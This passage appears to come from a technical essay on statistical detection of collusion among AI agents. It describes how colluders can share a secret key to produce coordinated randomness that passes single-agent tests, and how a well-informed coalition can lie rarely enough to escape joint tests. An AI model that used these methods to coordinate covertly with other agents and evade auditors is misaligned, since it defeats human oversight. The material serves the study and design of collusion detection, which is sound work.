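The size of the coalition is usually unknown as well. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and a test designed for pairs may be poor at detecting a group of five. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, no known test is the most powerful against every possible coalition.

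Ruling out innocent explanations is harder than searching, because more data may not help. The analyst has to compare collusion with the honest explanation that best fits the records. If honest agents with the same base model have a correlation of 0.25, a colluding pair with a correlation of 0.30 provides only 0.0016 nats of evidence per question, about a thirtieth of the earlier figure. Telling the colluding pair from an honest one would take about 3,700 questions, even if the analyst knew the honest correlation exactly. If some honest pairs also reach 0.30, the relative entropy is zero and no number of questions is enough.

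Mohsin and Rahman show how varied these explanations can be. Their comparison runs included honest private coordination, agents that refused to collude, agents that openly stated a preference, and groups under open pressure to choose the cheaper option. Each additional mechanism adds its own explanations. For instance, agents may trade alike because they share a budget rule. An extra record therefore helps in practice only if the analyst understands honest behavior in that mechanism well enough.

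### When every agent's whole record looks honest

Adding data from more mechanisms, however many, doesn't help a test that examines agents one at a time if collusion leaves the distribution of each agent's whole record unchanged. The earlier theorem about a single agent's bids also applies to a single agent's record of trades, votes and debate sides.

Joint data makes it harder for a coalition to avoid detection, because each agent's trades, votes and arguments must look normal together as well as separately. If a colluder trades on the truth but votes falsely, its trades and votes won't fit together normally. If it trades at a loss to match its votes, it may lose too much money to look honest.

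Colluders can still meet the condition without exchanging messages. In Xu and colleagues' construction, they share a secret key and combine it with public information about each round to calculate the same random number. Each uses this number in place of some of the random variation an honest agent would have. In a linked system, they could use it to choose a whole combination of trade, vote and debate side, with the same frequencies as honest agents. The number has to be new for every question. When Xu and colleagues carried half of it over from one round to the next, each bidder's own residuals became correlated over time, at 0.40 between neighboring rounds, which a single-agent test can detect.

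This kind of coordination can damage a vote as well as an auction. If five agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If three of them always vote together, those three decide every question, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though each agent's accuracy is still 70%.

A coalition could do more targeted damage if it is better informed than it appears. Suppose honest agents are wrong on 60 of 200 questions. Two better-informed colluders could also give 60 wrong answers each, but deliberately both be wrong on ten questions they want to influence. Two honest agents would share about 18 errors by chance. If the colluders' other errors were independent, they would share about 23. Testing only this pair, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, would catch them a little less than half the time. If the test had to be corrected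 for checking all 45 pairs among ten agents, it would catch them only about 5% of the time. So even a joint test will usually miss a well-informed coalition that lies rarely.

### When joint data help

Whether joint data makes coordinated misreporting easier or harder to detect depends on how the coalition behaves, how well the analyst can model honest agents, and who has access to the data. Without knowing which names belong to the same agent, the analyst can't distinguish an honest agent that trades under one name and votes under another from two colluders who have divided the work.

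| Condition | Effect of joint data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's behavior is fixed and the analyst knows how honest agents behave | Help, or at worst do nothing | The best test can ignore a useless record |
| Members divide the work between mechanisms | Help | Only a comparison of different mechanisms shows the connection |
| The extra record merely repeats another | Do nothing | It adds no evidence per question |
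| Each agent's whole record looks honest, and the test examines agents one at a time | Do nothing | Such a test flags colluders and honest agents equally often |
| Some honest pairs are as similar as the colluders | Do nothing | More questions can't separate the two explanations |
| Questions are few, comparisons are many, and most of the added records contain no evidence | Hurt | Stricter thresholds hide the real signal |
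| The analyst's model of an added mechanism leaves out a shared honest cause | Hurt | The test flags more honest agents |
| The analyst can't link identities across mechanisms | Help much less | One consistent agent can look like two colluders |
| Only the auditor can see the linked record | Help | Members can't use it to check on one another |
| All agents can see the linked record, with names | Can hurt | Members can verify votes and punish betrayal, although public trades also create chances to cheat |
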